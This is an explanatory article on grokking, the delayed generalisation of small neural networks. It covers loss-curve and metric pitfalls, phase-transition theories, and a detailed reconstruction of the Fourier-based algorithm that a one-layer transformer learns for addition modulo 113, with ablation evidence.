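# Explaining sudden generalisation in neural networks by reverse-engineering their circuits

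## Sudden generalisation, loss curves and circuits

Grokking occurs when a neural network fits its training examples, performs badly on new examples of the same kind for a long time, and then comes to handle the new ones almost perfectly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in small networks that learned arithmetic tables, and named it in *Grokking*. Researchers have since tried to explain it by working out which algorithm the trained network runs and tracking how that algorithm forms during training. This approach is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a network's internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. Part of the motive is that, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, tests on a half-trained network give limited assurance about the finished one if an ability can appear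 within a short stretch of training.

### How a network trains

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights. At each step, a program runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error as a single number, the loss, and computes the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The program then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This method is called gradient descent. The update is written as θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, L is the loss, and η is the learning rate, which controls the size of the step.

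The program adjusts the weights using only part of the data, called the training data. Researchers hold out the rest, the test data, to check whether the network has found a rule or only stored answers. A loss curve plots the loss on either set against training steps.

Test loss can climb for a long time while test accuracy stays flat. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the network gives the right answer the highest probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability on the right answer. At p = 0.6 the loss is 0.51 and at p = 0.99 it is 0.01, but both answers count as correct. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 97 possible answers has a loss of ln 97, about 4.6. A confidently wrong network has a higher loss, but its accuracy can hardly fall below the level of guessing.

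Many training runs also use weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks the weights. Power and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 1 in most of their experiments. With these settings, the common implementation multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step, in addition to applying the gradient's correction. A weight that the gradient no longer changes halves in about 700 steps. Weights stay large only if fitting the data keeps restoring them, so weight decay holds down the weight norm, the overall size of the weights. Researchers also save checkpoints, copies of the weights at chosen moments, so they can later examine the network as it was then.

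### What Power and colleagues found

Power and colleagues trained networks on tables of binary operations, such as division modulo 97 (arithmetic in which numbers wrap round after 96). Each network saw some entries of a table and had to fill in the rest. It received each number as a separate arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 follows 4. Each network was a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, but had only two layers and about 400,000 weights.

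In their best-known run, which trained on half of the division table, training accuracy was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy improved very little until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell. The run shows late generalisation more clearly than fast generalisation, since most of its steps lie between the first improvement in test accuracy and near-perfect test accuracy.

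The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. One task used a table for combining rearrangements of five objects. When the networks trained on 25–30% of its entries, removing one percentage point of the table from the training data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40–50%, while the time needed to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With much larger training sets, the two accuracy curves rose nearly together. On some operations, including x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalised within the steps allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

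Grokking therefore depends on particular conditions. It also occurs outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports a weaker form of it on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, under a slightly unusual set-up.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, here the symbols of an unfinished equation such as "a ∘ b =". The embedding is a table that turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (128 of them in the networks of Power and colleagues). Each position in the sequence then carries a running total, the residual stream, to which every later part adds its output. For one layer, leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write this as

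h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can read from. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and turns these scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses the weights to average information from those positions and adds the result to the stream. At the "=" sign, for instance, a head can fetch information about both a and b.

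The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream's values, passes it through a nonlinear function (often one that replaces negative values with zero), and adds the result back to the stream in a fixed direction. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible answer. A larger logit means a higher probability. Because each part adds its output to the stream, a researcher can split a logit into approximate contributions from single heads and neurons, which makes transformers easier to analyse than their size suggests.

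### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a part of the network that produces a given behaviour, described by what it computes. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph whose nodes are components such as heads and neurons, and whose edges are the paths that carry information between them.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a small circuit that predicts the closing quotation mark of a Python string, which must match the opening mark, single or double. One MLP neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes the two kinds. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the string, where the network predicts the matching mark. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the paper behind that account, the whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

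Researchers test such a claim by ablation, which means removing or replacing a component and checking how the network's performance changes. OpenAI's researchers found that the quotation circuit was sufficient for its task, because the network could still do the task with everything else removed, and necessary, because the network failed when they deleted the circuit's few edges. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of test on a network that had grokked, and its performance fell to chance when they removed a few frequencies.

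The quotation example is cleaner than most because OpenAI forced nearly all of that network's weights to zero during training to make its circuits easy to separate. In ordinary networks, several pathways often do the same job, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. Results, including the size of the circuit, also depend on what the researcher puts in place of the removed parts. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found that replacing activations with zero usually gave much smaller circuits for the same loss.

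### Four questions about the jump

"Why did the network suddenly generalise?" runs together several questions, and an answer to one can leave the others untouched.

After a network suddenly generalises, it computes its answers with an algorithm, and researchers need only a single late checkpoint to look for it. A low test loss indicates that the network has some rule that works beyond the training examples, but it does not identify the rule, because two different algorithms can give equally good answers. For modular addition, the algorithm turned out to involve rotations around a circle. Power and colleagues had a first hint of this in 2022, when they plotted the output weights of some networks that had learned the task and the numbers lay around a circle.

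A network's weights can change steadily while its test accuracy stays flat, though a flat curve alone doesn't establish that they are changing. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) tracked the weights of a network as it learned a simple task. Given a string of thirty 1s and 0s, it had to decide whether the first three digits included an odd number of 1s; the other 27 were irrelevant. The network first memorised its 1,200 training strings, and its test loss dropped sharply later. Most of the weights, however, moved smoothly from the memorising solution to the general one, and the drop came when weight decay removed the last weights attached to the irrelevant digits.

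It is also unclear why networks reach the general solution at all. Once a network has memorised its training data, the training loss is close to zero and does little to change the weights. The network also has enough capacity to keep memorising. When Power and colleagues shuffled the answers of up to 1,000 training equations, the networks learned these false entries perfectly, and the range of training-set sizes at which they generalised hardly shrank. Weight decay may be part of the explanation, since it more than halved the data needed compared with most of the other training methods they tried. It cannot be the whole explanation, because their million-step run generalised without it. They conjectured that random noise in training might push networks towards flatter regions, where small changes to the weights matter less. Across networks trained on the rearrangement task, sharper solutions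 tended to have lower test accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.80), which is suggestive but does not show which causes the other.

We still need to explain why the change is fast and why it comes when it does. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) argues that studies of circuits describe the representations that appear after generalisation but don't explain the length of the delay before it. Explaining the delay may not require circuits. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that it also occurs in ridge regression, a classical method that fits a linear formula while penalising large weights, and so has no attention heads or neurons to reverse-engineer. They also derived bounds on the length of the delay from the training settings. These bounds don't explain why the change is fast, because a long delay can also end in a slow improvement.

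A single loss curve cannot show what algorithm a network learned, what happened during the plateau, why the general solution won or what the timing depends on. It shows only that performance on new data changed, when, and over how many steps. An average over many abilities can hide even this, since some abilities may improve suddenly while the overall loss falls smoothly. Nanda and colleagues note that the cross-entropy of large language models falls smoothly with size while their scores on many benchmarks jump, and that cross-entropy does not explain why the jumps happen. Comparing loss curves from runs with different settings reveals more. Power and colleagues' data-size experiments show that the timing depends partly on the amount of data, and their weight-decay comparisons bear on why the general solution wins. Identifying the algorithm and what happens during the plateau requires examining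 the weights.

### When a description becomes an explanation

A loss curve labelled "memorisation", "plateau" and "generalisation" can describe training accurately without explaining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the similar example of a bird guidebook, where an entry can be accurate and explain nothing about the bird. Philosophers of science have proposed two standards for what an explanation must add.

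Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes", so an explanation must describe both the parts and what they do. For example, one nerve cell signals to another by releasing molecules that cross a gap and bind to receptors, which changes the second cell's voltage. Each step makes the next intelligible. If the stages are written A → B → C, the arrows stand for the activities that explain each change, and the explanation is incomplete wherever no one can say what the activity is. The three labels on the loss curve name stages but not the activities that connect them. In a transformer, the entities would be embeddings, heads and neurons, and the activities would be operations such as copying and adding.

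The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes James Woodward's interventionist standard, which requires an explanation to show how the outcome would have differed if its causes had been different. Birth control pills do not explain why a man who takes them does not become pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. Periodic patterns in a network's weights could likewise make no difference to its behaviour, and ablating them tests whether they do.

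An account can identify a cause without describing the mechanism. A randomised trial can show that a drug brings recovery without revealing how it works. Similarly, the data-size experiments support predictions about what a smaller training set would do, but they don't identify any part of the network. An account can also describe a mechanism without causal evidence, as when a diagram shows components that nobody has intervened on. The word "cause" is ambiguous too, because it covers two kinds of explanation. The philosopher Wesley Salmon separated constitutive explanations, which describe the inner workings of a thing, from etiological ones, which trace how it came about. Ablating a finished network supports a constitutive claim about the algorithm. Learning why that algorithm formed, or why it formed late, requires intervening on the training run.

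Philosophers disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. Carl Craver held that the classic Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse was only a "mechanism sketch", because it left out how the membrane channels open and close. Critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. The same disagreement arises over any theory that derives the delay in grokking from the weight norm without mentioning a circuit. Much depends on the phenomenon being explained, because what belongs to a mechanism is determined by its relevance to the phenomenon, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015). A wait of several hundred thousand steps, a steep rise in accuracy and a gradual fall in test loss are different phenomena, and they may have different mechanisms.

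## Establishing that there is a sudden change to explain

Some changes only look sudden because of how a researcher scored and plotted the results. The choice of score, time axis, averaging method and rule for dating the change can make a gradual improvement look like a jump, or hide a real one. Checking these choices takes much less work than reverse-engineering a network, so it should come first.

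### Scores that turn gradual improvement into a jump

Suppose a model must produce a five-token answer, which is scored as correct only if it matches exactly. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.50 to 0.95, the exact-match score rises from 0.03 to 0.77. Most of that gain comes after p = 0.70, where the score is still only 0.17.

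This arithmetic underlies a dispute about large language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many such jumps come from the metric. The error on each token shrinks smoothly as models grow, it argues, but a nonlinear or all-or-nothing score makes the improvement look sudden. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI gives the example of an addition problem, where exact matching penalises an answer that is off by one digit as heavily as one that is off by a billion. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced apparent jumps by applying harsh metrics to vision models, for which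 nobody had reported emergent abilities.

They also named two lesser causes, quoted by the technology site The Decoder: too little test data to measure the weaker models, and too few large models. A small test can make a weak model seem to lack the ability altogether. A model with p = 0.50 in the example above has a true exact-match score of 0.03, but on a test of 20 questions it will score zero slightly more often than not.

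The argument assumes that test loss falls smoothly as models grow. Grokking concerns a single network during training, and in the runs by Power and colleagues and by Pearce and colleagues, test loss did not change smoothly. Cross-entropy has no threshold, so a threshold in the scoring cannot produce a long rise or a late, sharp drop in test loss. The argument still applies to the accuracy curve, whose steepness can exaggerate how fast the underlying change was.

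Test loss can also be misleading, so researchers need to plot both loss and accuracy. Loss falls when a confidently wrong network becomes less confident, even if it has learned nothing about the question. A fall in test loss is good evidence of generalisation only when test accuracy also rises.

### A late jump with no change of algorithm

Even with both plots, a delayed rise in accuracy does not necessarily mean that the network switched from one method to another. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) demonstrates this in a model simple enough to solve exactly. A fixed "teacher" computes a weighted sum of random inputs, and a "student" of the same form learns to copy it by gradient descent. The student has no hidden layer and computes a weighted sum throughout training.

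Let D be the difference between the student's weights and the teacher's. The training loss is DᵀΣD, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The test loss, measured on new data, is DᵀD because new inputs vary equally in all directions. Gradient descent corrects D quickly in directions where the training inputs vary a lot and slowly where they vary little. Errors in the slow directions barely affect the training loss but contribute fully to the test loss, so the test loss falls later.

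Levi and colleagues then counted an answer as correct if its squared error was below a threshold ε. With this rule accuracy depends only on the loss L, through the formula erf(√(ε/2L)), where erf is the error function from statistics. Accuracy is about 8% when the loss is 100ε and 95% when it is ε/4. The training loss passes through this range first and the test loss follows, which gives the familiar pair of curves. For small ε, the lag between them is approximately

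Δt ≈ ln[1/(1 − √λ)] / [2η(1 − √λ)²],

where η is the learning rate and λ, which must be below 1, is the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. With η = 0.01, the formula gives a lag of about 700 steps when there are two examples per dimension (λ = 0.5) and about 56,000 steps at λ = 0.9. Nothing happens to the student at the moment its accuracy rises. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this setting is an artefact of how they defined accuracy.

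That conclusion does not necessarily hold for modular arithmetic. Levi and colleagues call the exact link between accuracy and loss a peculiarity of their model. Also, the test loss in the basic linear model falls throughout training, whereas in Power and colleagues' run it rose for a long time before falling. The linear model does show, however, that a late jump in accuracy alone is not enough to infer a change of algorithm.

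Other simple models support the same caution. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports grokking in linear models and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. Whether grokking appears can also depend on the choice of test data. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, describes a result by Das and colleagues on a linear classifier. The classifier's boundary settles quickly except for a small offset that training corrects slowly. This usually causes no grokking on ordinary test data, but it does when many test examples lie close to the boundary, because the final correction changes how the classifier labels them.

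### Time axes and dating the event

Papers on grokking often plot training steps on a logarithmic axis, where each factor of ten takes up the same width. On such an axis, the million-step run of Power and colleagues has a long plateau, from step 1,000 to step 100,000, followed by a rise half as wide. On a linear axis, the plateau takes up a tenth of the plot and the rise nearly all the rest. The logarithmic axis makes the early memorisation visible, but it also makes late changes look steeper. For example, a 5,000-step rise is about eight times wider on this axis if it starts at step 10,000 than if it starts at step 100,000. Plotting the run on both axes helps readers judge separately how late generalisation came and how fast it happened.

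Researchers also need an absolute rule for when the event happened. A relative rule, such as "the steepest point of the curve", finds an event in every run, including one whose accuracy rises only from 2% to 4%. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable absolute rule for modular arithmetic. Over the last 40 measurements, which span 1,000 training steps, test accuracy must average above 98% with a standard deviation below 0.02. Training accuracy must also exceed 99.5%. A brief spike does not count, and a run that never meets the standard is classed as not grokking. The time of the event also determines the lead time of any warning, so the rule matters for forecasting too.

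*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) shows why such a rule should mention both curves. Wang trained small networks on XOR, a logical function with only four possible inputs, and used all four for both training and evaluation. In the example run, both accuracies jumped together at epoch 27 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Because no inputs were held out, this abrupt change in learning cannot be delayed generalisation, as Wang acknowledges. Wang reports that a companion study found the same signature in a transformer trained on modular addition with a separate test set.

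### Single runs, averages and seeds

Training runs with identical settings can differ if they use different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's initial weights and other random choices. If ten runs each jump from 0% to 100% accuracy at different times, their average rises in small steps and may look like gradual learning. Researchers therefore need to look at individual runs before averaging them. They also need several runs, because they can't tell from one run whether its timing was typical.

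Random variation between training runs can also create an apparent jump between model sizes. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that many breakthroughs reflect a continuous change in the probability of a good outcome. Suppose every run ends near either 0% or 100% accuracy, and a somewhat larger model raises the share of successful runs from 40% to 60%. Mean accuracy rises by about 20 points, but the median jumps from near 0% to near 100%. A researcher who trains one model of each size could, by chance, see a jump at almost any size.

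Their experiments included synthetic tasks in which models handled sequences longer than those in training. Performance changed smoothly with model size for some seeds and suddenly for others. The later version, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, extends the finding to multiple-choice questions and grammar. It also leaves open the possibility of a real discontinuity, because the outcomes may split abruptly into two groups once models reach a certain capacity. In an earlier version, Zhao, Saphra and Kakade (2024) found that depth affected the chance of a successful run, while width improved the average performance of successful runs.

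These results concern model size, so they neither explain nor rule out a jump within one training run. They do limit what a circuit study can show, because a circuit recovered from one successful seed may explain how that network works but not why other seeds failed.

### What a first-order phase transition requires

Researchers often call grokking a phase transition. In physics, the term has a strict definition that a steep curve alone does not meet. Physicists track an order parameter, a quantity that distinguishes the phases (such as density for water and vapour), while varying a control parameter such as temperature. A true discontinuity exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system. In a finite system the change is smooth, so physicists test whether it sharpens as the system grows.

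At a first-order transition, two states are equally favoured, and the order parameter jumps as the favoured state changes from one to the other. The two can coexist, as droplets and vapour do. They are separated by a barrier of improbable intermediate states. In simulations of droplet formation, *Transition barrier at a first-order phase transition* (Janke, Schierz and Zierenberg, 2017) found that the barrier grows with the size of the system. Because of this barrier, a system can stay in its old state after the new one has become favoured, an effect called hysteresis.

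To apply this to a network, theorists treat the weights as the positions of particles and the training loss as energy. Entropy is the logarithm of the volume of weight settings that share some property, such as a given test accuracy. A barrier can arise because the intermediate settings have a higher loss, or because there are very few of them.

### Whether grokking is one

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) argued in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* that grokking is a first-order phase transition. They analysed networks trained with added random noise until the distribution of weights settled. In their first model, a network learns a target with a linear part and a cubic part, and the order parameter is how closely a neuron's weights align with the target's direction. The theory predicts a mixed phase in which some neurons have aligned and others have not,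 like droplets in vapour. They tested this with ensembles of 200 networks. As they scaled the networks up, a sharp transition developed at a noise variance of about 0.18.

Their second model learns modular addition. As the noise decreases, the calculated test error stays level and then falls by about 30% over a narrow range. This error is continuous, so the metric objection does not explain the drop. However, Rubin and colleagues varied the noise, the amount of data or the width of the network, and looked only at networks that had finished training. Their main approximation also removes the gap between training and test performance, although they observed that gap in separate experiments with limited data. The theory therefore supports a jump between kinds of trained network more directly than it explains a delay within one training run.

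Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, looked for an entropy barrier between memorising and generalising in one-layer transformers that learned arithmetic modulo 67 from half of the table. Their sampling method estimates the entropy of each combination of training loss and test accuracy by pushing the network away from combinations it has already visited. On the two tasks that showed grokking, they found no barrier at low training loss. The test accuracy of the highest-entropy states also varied continuously with training loss, whereas a first-order transition would require a jump.

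They propose that grokking resembles the relaxation of glass. A liquid that cools too fast freezes into a disordered state and then rearranges very slowly, with no single barrier to cross. Similarly, the optimiser quickly reaches a low training loss, where the gradients are tiny, and then drifts towards the far more numerous settings that generalise. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) adopts this reading and stresses that ordinary training stays among the rarer memorising settings for a long time, even though the generalising ones are accessible.

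The absence of a barrier on this map is weaker evidence than it appears. The map has only two coordinates, so a barrier along some other property of the weights might not show up on it. Zhang and colleagues also kept the amount of data fixed, whereas in Rubin and colleagues' theory the amount of data helps drive the transition. Zhang and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and data probably explain the disagreement.

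Bi and colleagues added the missing test of how the change depends on system size. They used the modulus p as the size and the fraction of the table used for training as the control parameter, and trained 50 seeds in each condition. Their order parameter measures how concentrated the variation in the network's internal representations is in its five strongest directions. As p grew, the change in this measure sharpened around a training fraction of about 0.4. The peak variation between seeds also kept growing, and a power law fitted this growth clearly better than a curve that levels off. Both results favour a transition over a smooth crossover, but Bi and colleagues tested only one levelling-off formula and only moduli from 53 to 397.

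They could not determine whether the transition is first-order. At the two largest moduli, a statistic computed from the spread between seeds turned negative, which suggests a first-order transition. But the seeds did not separate into two groups, as they should if two phases coexist. Like Rubin and colleagues, they measured only the final state of training, so even a firm answer would not settle the timing within a run.

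*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) examines the timing of the change in deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together, trained with a penalty on large weights. Strengthening a feature that is still weak increases the penalty by more than it reduces the error, so the network must cross a barrier of higher total loss (error plus penalty) before learning the feature lowers the loss. Random noise from training on small batches of examples eventually carries it across. A network with an ordinary random start found the best solution in about 10 epochs, while one started in a trapped state stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then escaped abruptly. In another experiment, with only 25 training examples, test error fell sharply after about 1,500 epochs.

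The experiments show that a barrier can produce a long wait and then a sudden improvement, but the researchers set up the trap themselves, and the randomly initialised network never got stuck in it. The training error also dropped when the network escaped, whereas in ordinary grokking the network has already fitted its training data before the sudden improvement. Small-batch noise cannot be necessary for every delay, since Levi and colleagues' linear students showed one while using the whole training set at each step. Ersoy and Wiesner's account predicts that the logarithm of the waiting time grows in proportion to the batch size divided by the learning rate, which others can test on modular arithmetic.

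## Reverse-engineering the trained network: modular addition

The best-known network that researchers have reverse-engineered after it grokked is a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) described the algorithm it had learned, and Nanda and colleagues tested that description more thoroughly the following year. Neel Nanda, who did most of the analysis, found the algorithm by studying the weights and had not predicted it.

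### The network and its training

The network receives the sequence "a b =" and, at the "=" sign, outputs a logit for each possible answer c from 0 to 112. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The transformer had one layer, with a residual stream of 128 numbers, four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. Each neuron applied ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The researchers left out layer normalisation, a rescaling step in most transformers that complicates this kind of analysis.

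Training ran for 40,000 epochs with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1. Every update used the whole training set, so one epoch was one step. In five runs with different seeds, the networks finished memorising by about epoch 1,400. In the main run, test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs. By the end of that run, the test loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the network typically gave the right answer a probability above 0.999999.

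### The discrete Fourier transform

The analysis depends on rewriting the network's numbers as sums of waves. A discrete Fourier transform expresses any list of 113 numbers, such as one coordinate of the embedding for each input from 0 to 112, as a constant plus 56 cosine waves and 56 sine waves. The waves of each kind complete 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 56 cycles along the list, and the number of cycles is the frequency, k. The transform turns the 113 numbers into 113 wave strengths without losing information.

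A list that repeats regularly needs only a few of the waves, while an irregular list needs nearly all of them at similar strengths. A neuron's activation depends on both a and b, so its transform uses products of a wave in a and a wave in b (counting the constant as a wave). There are 12,769 of these products. If only a handful have any strength, the neuron is computing a periodic function.

### The algorithm

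Each number can be placed on a dial with 113 marks. At frequency k, the number a sits at mark k × a, counting round the dial as many times as needed, so its angle is w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/113. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Addition on the dial is automatically modulo 113, because adding 113 to a number moves it k full turns, back to the same mark.

The network cannot add the angles directly, because it stores each one as a cosine and a sine. According to Nanda and colleagues, it works in three steps, at several frequencies in parallel. If A, B and C are the angles of a, b and a possible answer c at one frequency, the steps are:

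1. The embedding turns a into cos A and sin A, and b into cos B and sin B.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum:

   cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

   sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

3. The output weights compare the sum with every possible answer c:

   cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

The angle A + B − C equals w_k(a+b−c). The logit for c is the sum of cos(w_k(a+b−c)) over the key frequencies, which are the few frequencies that the trained network uses. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the right answer gets the highest logit.

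Nanda and Lieberum point out that producing cosines and sines is easy for the network. The embedding is a lookup table, so it can hold any value for each of the 113 inputs, including the cosine of an angle. The last step is also simple, because cos(w_k·c) and sin(w_k·c) are fixed numbers for each c, which the output weights can store. Multiplying a wave in a by a wave in b is harder, because it requires the nonlinear parts of the network.

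### A worked example

In the main run, the key frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If a = 50 and b = 80, the sum is 130, which is 17 modulo 113.

At frequency 14, the number 50 sits at mark 22, because 14 × 50 = 700 and 700 − 6 × 113 = 22. Likewise, 80 sits at mark 103. The two marks add up to 125, which wraps around to mark 12. The number 17 also sits at mark 12, so its score is cos(0) = 1. But 25 sits at mark 11 and scores cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.998, so this frequency alone barely separates 17 from 25.

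Choosing a different single frequency would not help. Because 113 is prime, every frequency spreads the 113 numbers over all 113 marks, so the right answer always has a close neighbour on each side. But the neighbours differ between frequencies. At frequency 35, the number 25 is 54 marks away from 17, almost on the opposite side of the dial, and scores −0.990. The table gives the scores of three candidate answers, with all five frequencies weighted equally.

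| Frequency | c = 17 (right) | c = 25 | c = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

With five frequencies, the score for 25 falls well below that of the correct answer, 17. The highest-scoring wrong answers are now 33 and 1, each 16 away from 17, and they score only about half as much. The trained network weights the waves at frequencies 42 and 52 about one and a half times as heavily as the other three.

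A rough calculation shows how much less a network has to amplify its waves when it uses the extra frequencies. If one logit exceeds another by d, its answer is e^d times as likely, so making 17 about nine million times as likely as its nearest rival requires a d of 16. A network with only frequency 14 would have to multiply its wave by about 10,000 to produce that gap, while one with all five frequencies would need a factor of about 7. Weight decay would therefore heavily penalise a network that relied on a single frequency.

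### How the network multiplies

Attention is one place where multiplication can happen, because a head multiplies the information it fetches by its attention weights. At the "=" sign, each head divides nearly all its attention between a and b. Nanda and colleagues found that the share going to a was close to

0.5 + α(cos(w_k·a) − cos(w_k·b)) + β(sin(w_k·a) − sin(w_k·b)),

with a single frequency k for each head and small constants α and β. This formula explained 98–99% of the variance in each head's attention. The fetched information also consists of waves in a and b, so multiplying out gives terms such as cos(w_k·a)cos(w_k·b), which the addition formulas need.

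Only two of the four heads worked this way, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two had opposite attention patterns that cancelled out, so together they just added more of the original waves to the residual stream. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay kept the embedding small and that these heads made up for it.

The MLP can also multiply, even though each neuron only adds up its inputs and applies ReLU, because the bend in ReLU mixes the inputs. For example, ReLU(0.5 + cos x + cos y) is roughly 0.71 + 0.70 cos x + 0.70 cos y + 0.43 cos x cos y, which includes the product cos x cos y. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simpler network, with no attention, to add modulo 23, then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x² or x⁴, which give the same output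 for x and −x. It fell to about 4%, the level of guessing among 23 answers, with x or x³, which do not. ReLU is half x plus half |x|, and the network relies on the |x| part.

### Evidence from the weights and activations

In a Fourier transform of the network's embedding, Nanda and colleagues found appreciable strength at only six of the 56 frequencies. If the network did not use waves, all 56 would have similar strengths. Five of the six were the key frequencies, and later parts of the network made little use of the sixth, frequency 31. The attention patterns and neuron activations were also periodic, and only 20 of the 12,769 possible components of the logits were significant. Nanda and Lieberum note that this periodic structure explains the circles in earlier plots of such networks, because plotting the cosine of a frequency against its sine gives a circle.

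Periodic patterns alone do not show that the network adds angles, so Nanda and colleagues next examined how it computes its logits. They multiplied the last two weight matrices to get a single map from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. This map could have depended on up to 113 independent combinations of neurons, but it depended almost entirely on about ten, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Removing these left under 0.55% of the map's size.

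They then measured what those ten combinations contained. At frequency 14, the combination that feeds the cosine output was approximately

44.6 cos(w₁₄·a)cos(w₁₄·b) − 43.6 sin(w₁₄·a)sin(w₁₄·b).

The addition formula requires two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. The architecture does not enforce this, but the trained network's coefficients satisfied it to within about 2%. For each of the ten combinations, a single term in the cosine or sine of a + b explained 93% to 98% of the variance.

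The logits fit the same pattern. There are about 1.4 million, one for each combination of a, b and c. A formula with only five adjustable numbers, the strengths of the five waves, explained 95% of their variance. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with the formula's output, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

Most individual neurons could also be described by a short formula. For 433 of the 512, waves of one key frequency and products of two such waves explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. Neurons with the same frequency formed a cluster that affected the logits only through waves of that frequency. The cluster for frequency 14, for instance, had 44 neurons. The network therefore contains five largely separate copies of the algorithm and adds their results at the end.

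### Evidence from ablation

To check that the network's answers depend on the parts they had described, Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed those parts.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cosines and sines of a + b in the MLP | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten combinations of neurons | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
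| Remove the ten combinations of neurons | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

Removing the ten combinations did by far the most damage. It raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers. Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss sharply, whereas removing any other frequency did no harm.

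The percentage improvements in the table are large but make almost no practical difference, because the loss was already close to zero. They help rule out a hidden second method, since deleting everything outside the key frequencies should have made the network worse if it relied on anything there. Nanda and Lieberum suggest that some of what they deleted was left over from memorisation, because the finished network still did slightly better on its training data than on new data. Nanda and colleagues later applied the same two kinds of ablation to earlier checkpoints, calling the resulting measures restricted loss and excluded loss.

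Ablation shows that the network needs these waves, but it is weaker evidence about how the network computes them, because different internal steps could produce similar logits.

### Other seeds and settings

The other four seeds gave similar results with different frequencies. One network used frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used only 40, 44 and 53. In all four, removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it.

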